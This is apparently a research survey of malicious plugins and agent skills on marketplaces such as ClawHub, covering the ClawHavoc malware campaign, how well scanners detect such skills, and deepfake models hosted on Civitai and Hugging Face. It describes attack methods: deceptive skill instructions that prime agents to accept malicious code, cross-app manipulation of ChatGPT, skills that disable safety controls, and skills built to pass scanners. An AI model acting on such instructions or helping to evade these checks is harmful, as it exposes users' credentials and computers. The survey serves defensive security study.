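OpenAI introduced apps inside ChatGPT in October 2025 and began accepting submissions that December, according to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI now calls them plugins again in its documentation. They appear in a directory shared by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and may include skills as well as connections to outside services.

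The app directory is far smaller than the GPT Store. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) counted 122 apps in December 2025 and 888 by early May 2026. Human reviewers could realistically examine that many, though 369 of them appeared in March alone.

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the current process for a plugin that connects to an outside service:

1. The developer proves their identity, or that of their company.
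2. They upload the plugin and prove that they control the web address of the service behind it.
3. Automated checks examine the plugin's description, any skills it contains and the tools its service offers. A tool is a single action, such as searching a user's notes.
4. The developer supplies a demonstration account, a video, five examples of requests the plugin should handle and three that it should refuse or handle safely.
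5. A review team decides whether to approve the plugin. A developer whose plugin it rejects can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal by email.

This is much more demanding than what a hobbyist faced when publishing a custom GPT. The identity check should make it harder for a banned builder to return under another name. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* also lists returning user data that the privacy policy doesn't mention as a common reason for rejection. Applying this rule consistently would address much of what Carrillo and colleagues found.

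The test examples are less reassuring because developers write them. They are good for checking whether a plugin works but poor at exposing anything its developer wants to hide. OpenAI also says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so it is unclear how closely a person looks at each plugin.

After a plugin is published, OpenAI scans each connected service every day. New tools stay unavailable until they pass automated checks. If a developer changes a tool's description, the old description stays in use until the new one passes.

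OpenAI has less control over what the plugin does, because the service runs on the developer's computers. OpenAI acknowledges that changes there take effect before a scan can find or approve them. A developer could keep a tool's approved description and change the code behind it, as researchers found with Amazon's Alexa skills. OpenAI can investigate user reports and remove the plugin, but by then some people will already have used it.

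Reviewing plugins one at a time can also miss harm that arises when people use several together. Wang and colleagues showed in tests on six ChatGPT models that a malicious app could influence how ChatGPT used another app in the same conversation. They kept their test apps in their own accounts and never published them, so the experiment shows a weakness in ChatGPT's design but not whether OpenAI's reviewers would have approved the malicious app.

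## How many malicious skills get into agent-skill marketplaces?

At the start of February 2026, about 12% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious. Later studies, which covered far more skills and used different methods, estimated the share on ClawHub and other sites at roughly 0.1% to 0.3%. That still amounts to thousands of malicious skills across all the sites, and some of those on ClawHub had passed its checks.

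### Why a malicious skill can do more damage than a custom GPT

A malicious skill can often open the files on a user's laptop, because the agent runs it there with the user's own permissions. A malicious custom GPT doesn't have that access, but it can give bad advice, display a harmful link or pass on what the user types.

The agent also decides when to use a skill. At first it sees only each skill's name, location and short description, and it loads the full instructions when the description seems to fit the task (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, 2026). A question about tomorrow's weather could therefore trigger a malicious weather skill that the user installed weeks ago and forgot.

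Harmful instructions in plain English are also harder to guard against in a skill. Many defences rely on separating the instructions an agent should follow from material it should only read. For example, an agent summarising a web page should ignore any commands on the page. This doesn't work for skills, because the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in them. An instruction to upload a folder of passwords can look much like a legitimate instruction to upload a finished report.

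Attackers often combine malicious code with deceptive instructions. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, examined 76 malicious skills. All of them contained malicious code, and 91% also contained deceptive instructions. The researchers think the instructions prepare the agent to accept code that a person would normally reject.

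### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub opened in January 2026 with fewer than 2,000 skills, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). Anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish there. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. Four days later, seven accounts released 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

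The security company Koi (2026) made the attack public on 1 February. Its researcher Oren Yomtov, working with his OpenClaw agent, had audited all 2,857 skills on the site and found 341 malicious ones. Koi attributed 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The attackers chose subjects that would attract people with something worth stealing. Koi counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency users and 34 for people who bet on prediction markets. It also found 57 YouTube utilities, which would appeal to almost anyone, and 29 skills with names similar to ClawHub's, meant to catch people who mistyped that name.

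Most of the skills included instructions to install an extra program first, and that program was malware. The Mac version stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and criminals could rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. The Windows version could record keystrokes.

The six skills outside the main campaign used other methods. Two did search a prediction market but also gave an attacker control of the computer. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outsider.

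On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) also reported that the service had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills in a few days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported more than 230 on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February.

OpenClaw first removed malicious skills by hand, and according to Antiy it had removed those it knew about by 3 February. It also began automatically hiding any skill that three different users had reported. But on 5 February, Antiy could still reach 60 malicious packages from one account, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that eight of the 76 malicious skills they had identified were still available.

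OpenClaw announced its VirusTotal scanning on 7 February, a date that Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* confirms. Nine days later, Koi raised its count of malicious skills to 824. By then, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 listings. The new finds included fake security scanners aimed at people trying to protect themselves from such attacks.

### Why early counts ranged from 76 to 1,184

Between 1 and 5 February, Koi counted 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted 76, and Antiy counted 1,184. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because each team counted something different.

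Koi audited the skills that were on ClawHub at the time, while Antiy searched the registry's whole history, including skills that OpenClaw had already removed. If OpenClaw removed an attacker's 30 skills and the attacker then published 30 more, Koi's method would count 30 and Antiy's would count 60. Koi's figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to browse ClawHub, and Antiy's is a better measure of how much malware attackers published.

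Copies also inflate the totals. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages Antiy counted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted it again if somebody republished it under a new name or from a new account. Antiy lists version numbers for some packages, so it may have counted an updated skill more than once.

The true total is certainly higher than 76, which counts only the skills that the Snyk researchers had confirmed by hand. They had not had time to review everything their scanner flagged. The scanner had found at least one critical problem in 534 of the 3,984 skills that ClawHub had ever hosted, or 13.4%. Many of those were probably part of ClawHavoc, but a critical problem doesn't prove bad intent. For example, the scanner flags downloads from unfamiliar sources, which an honest hobbyist's skill may also contain.

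Studies that count every risky skill can report a very high share. Tencent cites SkillProbe, an audit of 2,500 ClawHub skills by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in which more than 90% of the most downloaded skills failed. Most developers of the failed skills were presumably careless or ambitious and had no criminal intent.

### Malicious skills that passed ClawHub's checks

In April, Tencent scanned nearly 50,000 ClawHub skills with its own tool, AI-Infra-Guard. It found that much of the crude malware from the first wave was gone but better-disguised skills remained. One of these had passed ClawHub's official checks and could have let an outsider take control of the user's computer. The outsider's server no longer responded, so Tencent imitated it to show how the attack would work. The script's name suggests somebody wrote it as a demonstration, so it may not have come from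 a criminal.

In June, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported five malicious skills that it had found between February and May and that ClawHub had not blocked:

- **Password stealers.** Three skills delivered malware for Macs. Two of them posed as assistants for financial traders and used the same kind of lure as more than 300 skills in the original ClawHavoc campaign. ClawHub had passed one and given no verdict on the other.
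- **Hidden commissions.** One skill claimed to compare banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges, but directed users to links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time after installation.
- **Market manipulation.** One skill had users' agents pool their cryptocurrency to launch a new digital token. The operator would buy first at the lowest price and could then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

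OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. It should have removed the third password stealer sooner, because JFrog had disclosed it in March and anyone could still download it in mid-May.

Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so these five cases don't show how often ClawHub's checks fail. They do show that the checks could miss both familiar and new attacks. The commission scheme is a borderline case because many ordinary comparison websites earn commissions, and a researcher looking only for malware might not have counted this skill. Unit 42 had another reason to distrust it, because its product list came from a web address that researchers had linked to earlier attacks.

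### A scan of 134,934 skills

Etteib and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, ran a much larger search. They collected skills from ClawHub, skills.sh and LobeHub, another skill marketplace, and scanned them in two ways. In the first scan, a small language model picked out the five passages in each skill to which it gave the most weight, or "attention", and a larger model judged whether any of them was malicious. In the second, the larger model read every skill in full. The researchers estimated that the larger model cost $34 for the first scan and $76 for the second.

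Two of the researchers then read 359 flagged skills in full. They agreed that 131 were malicious, 27 were false alarms and 80 were tools for security testing or hacking that did not attack their own users. They could not settle the remaining 121.

| Marketplace | Skills scanned | Flagged | Confirmed malicious | Share of skills scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LobeHub | 102,194 | 258 | 83 | 0.08% |
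| ClawHub | 30,228 | 101 | 48 | 0.16% |
| skills.sh | 2,512 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 134,934 | 359 | 131 | 0.10% |

Of the 131 malicious skills, 49 were obviously malicious. Some had words such as "stealer" in their titles, and the researchers suspect that people uploaded them for testing. The other 82 were disguised as useful tools, so a user could easily install one by mistake. For example, one was described as a secure backup for passwords and keys but sent them to an attacker.

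Most of the 82 hidden malicious skills either stole credentials (35) or installed malware (34). Four recorded the user's conversations with the agent, and another four switched off safety controls. The researchers also found five groups of skills, 19 in all, whose apparently unrelated authors used the same servers. There are therefore probably fewer attackers than the number of skills suggests.

The 0.10% figure is a minimum. Some of the 121 disputed skills may have been malicious, and the researchers did not look for attacks in separate script files. In a laboratory test, their main method also caught only 11 of the 21 skills in which they had planted an attack. In the real marketplaces it caught 109 of the 131 confirmed cases, and the full reading found the rest. If the method missed real attacks at the laboratory rate, the true total would be about 210, still less than 0.2% of the skills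 scanned.

The collection included so few skills from skills.sh that, at the rates found on the other two sites, the researchers would have expected only two to four malicious ones, so finding none offers limited reassurance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also found no critical problems on skills.sh, but they examined only its 100 most popular skills.

ESET (2026), a Slovak antivirus company, analysed an even larger set of 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May. It found 25,000 suspicious skills (2.8%) and more than 3,000 malicious ones (0.3%). Its malicious group included skills that use well-known hacking tools. Etteib and colleagues put such tools in a separate category unless they attacked the user, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

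ESET also reported that malicious skills increased fivefold between March and May (Lagonsin, 2026, *ESET warns of AI abuse & quishing surge in attacks*). ClawHub roughly doubled in size between March and late June, so its growth could account for some of the rise, but probably not all of it.

### Did scanning reduce the share of malicious skills?

The table lists the main measurements in order, including the verdicts ClawHub's own review system gave on 31 May, which Koc and colleagues published.

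| Source | Date | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi | 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 2026 | 30,228 on ClawHub | 48 | 0.16% |
| ESET | March to May 2026 | 900,000 from several repositories | Over 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 | 0.3% |

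Etteib and colleagues say only that their copy of ClawHub dates from 2026. They may have made it around March, because the site had about 33,000 listings then. The share of malicious skills may have been even higher than Koi's figure in OpenClaw's first weeks. Unit 42 cites an estimate by Bitdefender, another security company, that about 17% of the skills it analysed from that period were malicious.

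Much of the fall in the share of malicious skills, from 12% to 0.3%, comes from ClawHub's growth rather than from scanning. If the 341 malicious skills that Koi found had all stayed on the site, they would have made up only 0.5% of its listings at the end of May. OpenClaw had also begun removing malicious skills by hand before VirusTotal started scanning.

The early figure also depended almost entirely on one campaign. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the later results. The later figures may therefore be typical of a skill marketplace when nobody is flooding it with malware.

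Scanning may still have prevented another attack on the scale of ClawHavoc. Hundreds of nearly identical skills should be the easiest kind of attack for a scanner to recognise, and none of the later studies found a campaign that made up as large a share of ClawHub. But two of the password stealers that Unit 42 found had reused ClawHavoc's approach and got through, and some attackers may have moved to other sites. The number of malicious uploads that ClawHub blocks would help settle the question, but outsiders can't work it out from the public listings because ClawHub now withholds new releases until its checks finish.

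### Campaigns in the second half of 2026

The most recent reports give the number of malicious skills but not their share of a marketplace. In November, the security company Acronis reported more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills (Pogorelec, 2026, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*). They posed as utilities and installed password stealers, cryptocurrency miners and programs that give an attacker access to the computer. This total can't be added to Koi's or Antiy's, because many of the same skills may appear in all three.

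In another campaign, mainly on GitHub, an attacker had been publishing fake "improved" versions of popular coding-agent skills since July. These installed a password stealer on Windows. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the security company AIR found the malware in 487 public repositories on 26 November, even though the attacker's original account was gone. Of these, 413 were forks, or copies of a project made under another account, so counting repositories makes the campaign look much larger than counting distinct skills would.

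Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one of the malicious skills also appeared on skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits and was still listed. Etteib and colleagues had found no malicious skills on that site.

### What is known about victims

There is no reliable count of people harmed by malicious skills, so most reports give downloads instead. The 60 packages that Antiy could still reach on 5 February had a total of 14,285 downloads, but some users may have stopped when they saw the strange request to install another program, and security researchers also download malicious skills.

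In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that the security company Zenity Labs had found a family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads. The attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Many people may therefore have downloaded a harmless version and been at risk only if they later received the altered one.

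Download counts can also be false. In March, researchers at Silverfort, another security company, found a flaw in ClawHub that let anyone raise a skill's count, according to Tencent. They used it to push their own test skill to the top of the rankings. Inflating a malicious skill's count can lead to more installs, because OpenClaw agents that choose their own skills tend to pick the most downloaded ones.

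The most dramatic figures have the weakest support. Tencent writes that ClawHavoc led to 247,693 confirmed installations and the theft of $2.3 million in cryptocurrency, but gives no source for either number. The installation figure averages 209 for each of the 1,184 malicious skills, close to the average of 238 downloads for Antiy's 60 packages, so it may be a download total relabelled as installations. Koi, which discovered the campaign, gave no figure for the amount stolen.

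The campaign that AIR found in November is clearer evidence of real damage. The attacker used a stolen GitHub access key to put malware into 20 repositories belonging to real developers, but may have obtained the key without using a malicious skill.

There are probably other victims who have not come forward. Unit 42 found that servers from the first ClawHavoc campaign were still active more than three months after Koi exposed it, and criminals are unlikely to run an operation that long if it earns nothing. Password theft is also easy to miss. Someone whose cryptocurrency disappeared in March might never connect the loss with a YouTube skill they installed in January.

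## What does a scanner's flag, or a clean result, tell a user?

Most flags on agent skills are false alarms, even from a good scanner, because so few skills are malicious. If a scanner judges 99% of malicious skills and 99% of honest ones correctly, only about one flag in seven points to a malicious skill. A clean result is usually right for the same reason, but it gives the user little new information if the scanner misses most attacks.

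### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, traced what becomes of a flag when somebody follows it up. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from SkillsMP and skills.rest and narrowed them down in three stages:

1. They searched each skill's scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords. A language model looked for manipulative instructions. This static analysis flagged 4,287 skills.
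2. They ran all 4,287 in isolation for up to a minute each, with fake passwords and keys as bait. In this dynamic analysis, 762 skills showed a warning sign, such as sending the bait to an outside server.
3. Two researchers separately reviewed the code and behaviour of those 762. They counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it so, which left 157.

| Group of skills | Number | Share confirmed as malicious |
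|---|---|---|
| All skills collected | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Flagged by static analysis | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Showed a warning sign when run | 762 | 20.6% |

A static flag was therefore correct about one time in 27, and a warning sign during a run was correct about one time in five. Most of the 605 skills that the reviewers did not confirm as malicious were legitimate tools for security work, such as password managers. The researchers reported the 157 malicious skills, and the sites eventually removed them all. One publisher who imitated well-known brands had uploaded 85 of them.

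Liu and colleagues also give two precision figures that don't come from these counts. The first is for Cisco's scanner using fixed rules alone, whose precision they put at 1.1% at most. This upper limit assumes that the scanner caught all 157 malicious skills, in which case it would have raised roughly 14,000 flags.

The second figure, 99.6%, is for the researchers' own behavioural checks and comes from a separate test on 150 malicious and 150 honest skills. The same process had already confirmed the malicious ones as malicious. The honest ones came from the 94,093 skills that had matched no suspicious pattern, so the test left out difficult cases such as the password managers. The researchers also report an average of 0.6 false alarms per round over five rounds of testing, which would put precision nearer 98%. Either way, the figure doesn't mean that a warning sign during a run is right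 99.6% of the time.

When Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had labeled malicious, they confirmed only 95, judged 34 benign, and found the other 28 risky or of uncertain intent. Liu and colleagues had treated the removal of all 157 as independent confirmation of their labels, but the sites evidently removed the 34 benign-rated skills too, so a marketplace may simply take down whatever a credible researcher reports.

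The study also missed some attacks. Liu and colleagues examined 413 of the 4,130 skills that static analysis had flagged but they had not confirmed as malicious. Of these, 1.9% were malicious skills whose attack took more than one session, which suggests about 78 in the whole group. Another 93.2% contained code that runs only under some condition and had not run within the minute allowed. If this code is dormant malware, as the researchers call it, the true total is about 4,000 rather than 157, but that is hard to reconcile with their finding that most of the 605 skills they cleared by hand were legitimate tools. They also ran only a small sample of the 94,093 skills that had matched no pattern.

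### Why a good scanner still raises mostly false alarms

How far a user can trust a flag depends on the base rate, which is the share of all uploads that are harmful, as well as on the scanner. If b is the base rate, r the scanner's recall and f its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless uploads it flags), then:

precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

If 0.16% of skills are malicious, as Liu and colleagues found, then 100,000 skills would include 160 malicious ones and 99,840 benign ones. A scanner that classifies 99% of each group correctly would flag about 158 of the malicious skills and 998 of the benign ones. Only 158 of its 1,156 flags would be correct, a precision of about 14%.

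Malicious model files seem to be even rarer. Malspark found five in 226,310 repositories with GGUF files. A scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 2,263 false alarms across those repositories, so only about one flag in 460 would be correct.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) measured how common malicious models are across a wider range of file formats. The paper's tool, ModelShield, runs each model and monitors what it does to the computer. Among 145,000 models from three sites, it found 41 malicious ones (0.03%), all on Hugging Face. A scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 1,450 harmless models in the same set. Four existing scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41, though this comparison favours ModelShield because it leaves out any malicious model that ModelShield missed.

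Each study can count only the attacks its methods detect, so all these base rates are lower bounds for the kinds of harm the studies looked for, unless researchers labelled some honest uploads malicious by mistake. If the true share of malicious skills were 1.6% instead of 0.16%, 62% of the flags from the same 99% scanner would be correct. On ClawHub at the start of February 2026, when about 12% of skills were malicious, 93% would have been correct. A flag is therefore much more likely to be correct during an attack campaign than in a quiet month.

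A scanner can also overcome a low base rate by being very selective. Etteib and colleagues flagged so few skills that at least 36% of their flags were right, but their main method missed almost half of the attacks in their laboratory test.

A clean result is more likely to be correct than a flag. The 99% scanner would miss about two of the 160 malicious skills, so a clean result would lower the risk that a skill is malicious from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 62,000. A clean result from a scanner that catches half of malicious skills would only halve the risk.

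### How often scanners agree

Users of ClawHub can see results from several scanners, which seldom flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's static scanner on the latest versions of 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, or 52.8%. Of those, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. Just 468 skills, or 0.69% of all 67,453, had flags from all three.

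Any two scanners both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. The overlap was small partly because SkillSpector flagged far more skills than the others, but even accounting for that, the scanners agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. For example, SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills and 63% of those that VirusTotal had flagged.

Similarly, *Context Matters* (2026) reports that on skills.sh, two scanners flagged the same skill in 1,629 cases and three did so in 540.

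Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things: VirusTotal for known malware, the static scanner for risky code and text, and SkillSpector for instructions that give an agent too much power. A clean result from one scanner is therefore weak evidence that another scanner's flag is wrong.

The next table shows how ClawScan, ClawHub's own review system, judged the skills that each scanner flagged. The percentages are calculated from the counts that Koc and colleagues published.

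| Scanner result | Skills | Judged clean | Judged suspicious | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by VirusTotal | 5,225 | 35.3% | 61.8% | 2.9% |
| Flagged by the static scanner | 4,434 | 30.6% | 68.9% | 0.6% |
| Flagged by SkillSpector | 32,856 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 0.04% |
| No flag from any of the three | 31,853 | 83.1% | 16.7% | 0.16% |

Even a VirusTotal flag led to a verdict of "malicious" less than 3% of the time. But these verdicts come from a language model that was given the scanners' results, so the table shows how ClawHub treats flags, not how often they are correct.

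SkillSpector's figure is also misleadingly low, because 192 of the 206 malicious skills had no SkillSpector result. SkillSpector flagged all of the other 14. Koc and colleagues attribute the low figure to its focus on instructions rather than bundled code, but the data don't show that it overlooks malware.

### SkillScreen, SKILLLITE and the scanners in use

In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 6,800 labelled skills, aiming to catch more attacks while flagging fewer honest skills. The model reads a skill's main instruction file and scores how likely the skill is to be malicious. In their main test, it caught 95.6% of malicious skills and flagged 3.3% of honest ones. About 99% of the skills it flagged were malicious, but that figure is high partly because 77% of the skills in the test were malicious.

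SkillScreen did much worse on harmless skills from unfamiliar sources, flagging 36% of them. One of those sources had generated 90 harmless and 90 malicious skills from the same template, changing only the commands, and SkillScreen flagged all 180. It had evidently learned to recognize the sources in its training data, as well as attacks.

When Huang and colleagues set SkillScreen to catch 99% of attacks, it also flagged about 21% of non-malicious skills. They calculate that, at this setting, 34% of flagged skills would be malicious if one in ten of all skills were, and 4.5% if one in a hundred were. They recommend using SkillScreen to choose skills for human review.

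Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, designed a detector for small language models that a company can run on its own computers. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary programs search the whole skill for sensitive behaviour, such as running commands or contacting a server.
2. A language model reads the description and works out what the skill should need to do.
3. SKILLLITE puts each piece of evidence together with the surrounding code and the skill's purpose.
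4. The language model decides whether the purpose justifies the behaviour.

The second step matters a great deal. Without it, recall on one benchmark fell from 96% to 29%.

With all four steps, SKILLLITE had 97.1% precision and 96.1% recall on that benchmark, and 94.4% precision and 86.9% recall on another. On a mix of the 157 marketplace skills from Liu and colleagues' study and 299 benign ones, its precision was 89.2% and its recall was 73.7%, so it missed 41 of the 157. Some of those 41 may be among the 34 that Yang and colleagues consider benign.

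Yang and colleagues tested six detectors, including four that marketplaces use, on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The table shows the best result for each of five of these detectors, alongside the two newer systems. The last column applies the formula above to a marketplace where 0.16% of skills are malicious.

| Detector | Recall | Honest skills flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at a 0.16% base rate |
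|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, a free community tool | 93.0% | 6.3% | 95.7% | 2.3% |
| Cisco's scanner | 95.1% | 17.8% | 88.9% | 0.8% |
| SkillSpector | 94.2% | 22.2% | 86.4% | 0.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.1% | 8.5% | 93.8% | 1.6% |
| ClawHub's static scanner | 7.4% | 0% | 100% | Uncertain |
| SkillScreen, main test | 95.6% | 3.3% | 99% | 4.4% |
| SkillScreen, unfamiliar sources | 97.3% | 36.0% | 81% | 0.4% |
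| SKILLLITE, marketplace skills | 73.7% | 4.8% | 89.2% | 2.4% |

The detectors look impressive in the tests because so many of the test skills are malicious. At a realistic rate of malicious skills, fewer than one in 20 flags from any detector with a figure in the last column would be correct. The studies tested different skills, so small differences between rows from different studies mean little.

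ClawHub's static scanner has the opposite problem. It missed 820 of the 886 malicious skills, so a clean result is almost no evidence that a skill is safe. But it wrongly blocked none of the 591 benign skills, so a block deserves attention. Its precision on a real marketplace is uncertain because 591 skills are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of, say, 0.5%, which would produce hundreds of false alarms among 100,000 skills.

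Scanners may perform worse on real marketplaces than in these tests. Among the ClawHub skills for which Yang and colleagues had SkillSpector results, the scanner recommended against installing 45.8%, about twice its false-alarm rate in their test. A scanner's results can also vary between tests. Cisco's scanner, using fixed rules, flagged 12% of honest skills in Yang and colleagues' study. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which used a different cutoff, it caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 honest ones (55%).

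A scanner can even give different results when it examines the same skill again. Yang and colleagues ran each language-model scanner three times on the skills from Liu and colleagues' study that they had classed as malicious or benign. AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict at least once on 64% of them, and SkillSpector on 57%. The scanners' overall scores changed far less, because errors in one direction partly cancelled errors in the other, so a stable overall score gives little assurance to a user deciding whether to install a particular skill.

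### Why honest skills get flagged and malicious ones pass

Many honest skills do the same things as malicious ones. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind false alarms and traced 36% to skills that handled passwords, keys or local files. For example, a scanner blocked a skill that makes phone calls for its user because the skill sent an access key to the phone service that had issued it. Most online services recognise their customers by such keys.

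Scanners regularly flag uploads from honest publishers. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of skills for researchers. The library's maintainers publish their scan results, and in July 2026 their scanner did not mark 16 of the skills as safe, and 11 had at least one critical finding. The maintainers found that the scanner repeatedly raises false alarms about skills that read their own key and contact their own service. They ask users to check each finding against the skill before acting on it.

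When a scanner that uses a language model misses an attack, it has usually detected the malicious behaviour but rated it too low or classified it as harmless. This was true of 64% to 90% of misses, depending on the scanner. A user who opens the full report may therefore find a warning that the overall verdict left out.

Better instructions can reduce both kinds of error. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address mistakes they had found, then tested it on new skills. With GPT-5.4, false alarms on one set of 150 honest skills fell from about 66 to 9, and missed attacks fell from about 11 to 6. On an unfamiliar benchmark, however, one smaller model missed slightly more attacks than before.

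### Determined attackers and careless ones

In *The sorry state of skill distribution*, the security company Trail of Bits reports that it got four malicious test skills past the scanners it tried, and built three of them in under an hour. It concludes that nobody should leave the decision to trust a skill to a scanner.

Trail of Bits also describes legitimate skills that look suspicious. Anthropic's official skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files each include a script that works around a restriction on the computer where the skill runs. Trail of Bits found it hard to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious, yet the script probably has a legitimate purpose. Cisco's scanner rated the problem as low based on the explanation in the script, while one of its fixed rules rated it as medium. The files alone can't prove such an explanation, so a scanner has to either rely on it without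 proof or flag a legitimate skill.

One counterargument is that most attackers put in less effort than Trail of Bits, which set out to defeat the scanners. Its test shows that a capable attacker can get a clean result, but not what share of real attacks would. Yang and colleagues conclude that current detectors give "meaningful protection". On their two collections of skills from real marketplaces, skill-vetter had average F1 scores of 97% and 89%, so it caught most of the attacks that criminals and pranksters had published.

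Some of those attacks would be easy to stop. The 85 brand-imitating skills that Liu and colleagues traced to one publisher shared 26 identical lines of text. A marketplace that compared new uploads with known malicious ones could have caught the rest after finding one. A clean result therefore gives more assurance against mass-produced attacks like these than against an attacker who tested a skill on the same scanner before publishing it.

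## What happens to add-ons whose stated purpose is the harm?

Many of these add-ons stay online, including some that plainly break the host's rules. A moderator can recognise an adapter with an actress's name and a pornographic file name, or a language model whose page advertises it for hacking, without a scanner. Whether the site removes them depends on what it forbids and how strictly it enforces its rules. Hugging Face has strict rules against sexual deepfakes but enforces them unevenly. It is much more permissive toward uncensored models, which no longer refuse harmful requests.

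### Deepfake models on Civitai

By the end of 2024, Civitai offered 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded about 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected these figures for *Deepfakes on Demand* through the site's public data service. They counted every tagged model as a deepfake model because nearly all of those they looked at were meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. Four in five of the tagged models were LoRA adapters.

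Uploaders used the word "celebrity" loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one of these depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The number of models intended for sexual images is harder to estimate. About 14.5% had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% had "nude" and 0.1% had "nsfw" (not safe for work). Tags are a poor guide because Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit ones. Hawkins and colleagues decided on ethical grounds not to generate any pictures, so they couldn't check what the models produced. An adapter trained on ordinary photographs of a woman's face can also make sexual images of her if the user combines it with a pornographic image model. The 34,439 models are therefore best understood as tools for depicting real people, and people used an unknown share of them for pornography.

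The study's best-known figure, that 96% of deepfake models target women, comes from a smaller sample. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for versions of two free image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, left out those with few downloads, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, using names and descriptions. About 2,080 were deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. In the larger collection, 97 of the 100 most downloaded models also depicted women.

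Deepfakes made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions in the sample but 29% of the Flux versions. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December deepfakes accounted for 44% of the Flux adapters on Civitai. Better image quality and easier training probably contributed. Some uploaders said they had needed only about 20 photographs of a person, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes.

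### What the two sites' rules covered

Nearly all these models were on Civitai, partly because the site's rules at the time of the study prohibited sexual pictures of real people but didn't clearly prohibit models that could make them. An uploader could comply with the wording of the rules by illustrating an adapter's page with clothed pictures, even if the description hinted at another use.

Hugging Face's policy had no such gap. It forbade content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented". Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 deepfake models there, and none of their pages mentioned consent. Civitai had far more, but the stricter rule may not explain the difference, because people use Hugging Face much less for image generation than for other purposes.

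Civitai was more effective against models for making child sexual abuse material. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload them and removing five to ten a month, and the researchers found no model designed to make realistic pictures of minors. People usually exchange this material in private, so a search of public pages would miss most of it. Even so, Civitai could evidently block uploads when it had a clear rule and worked to enforce it.

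Hugging Face's enforcement came under more scrutiny in July 2025, after Civitai banned models of real people and users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported dozens of adapters with explicit file names that were designed for making pornographic images of female celebrities. One used a teenage-looking likeness of an actress and had been available for almost five months. The adapters were not hard to find, because a public tool let anyone search the re-uploaded collection. A few accounts had uploaded much of it.

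Transformer sent Hugging Face links to every model it had reviewed. The company removed some but not all of the models, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Its head of communications said that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and encouraged people to report anything they found. She didn't answer when asked whether the company looked for such models itself.

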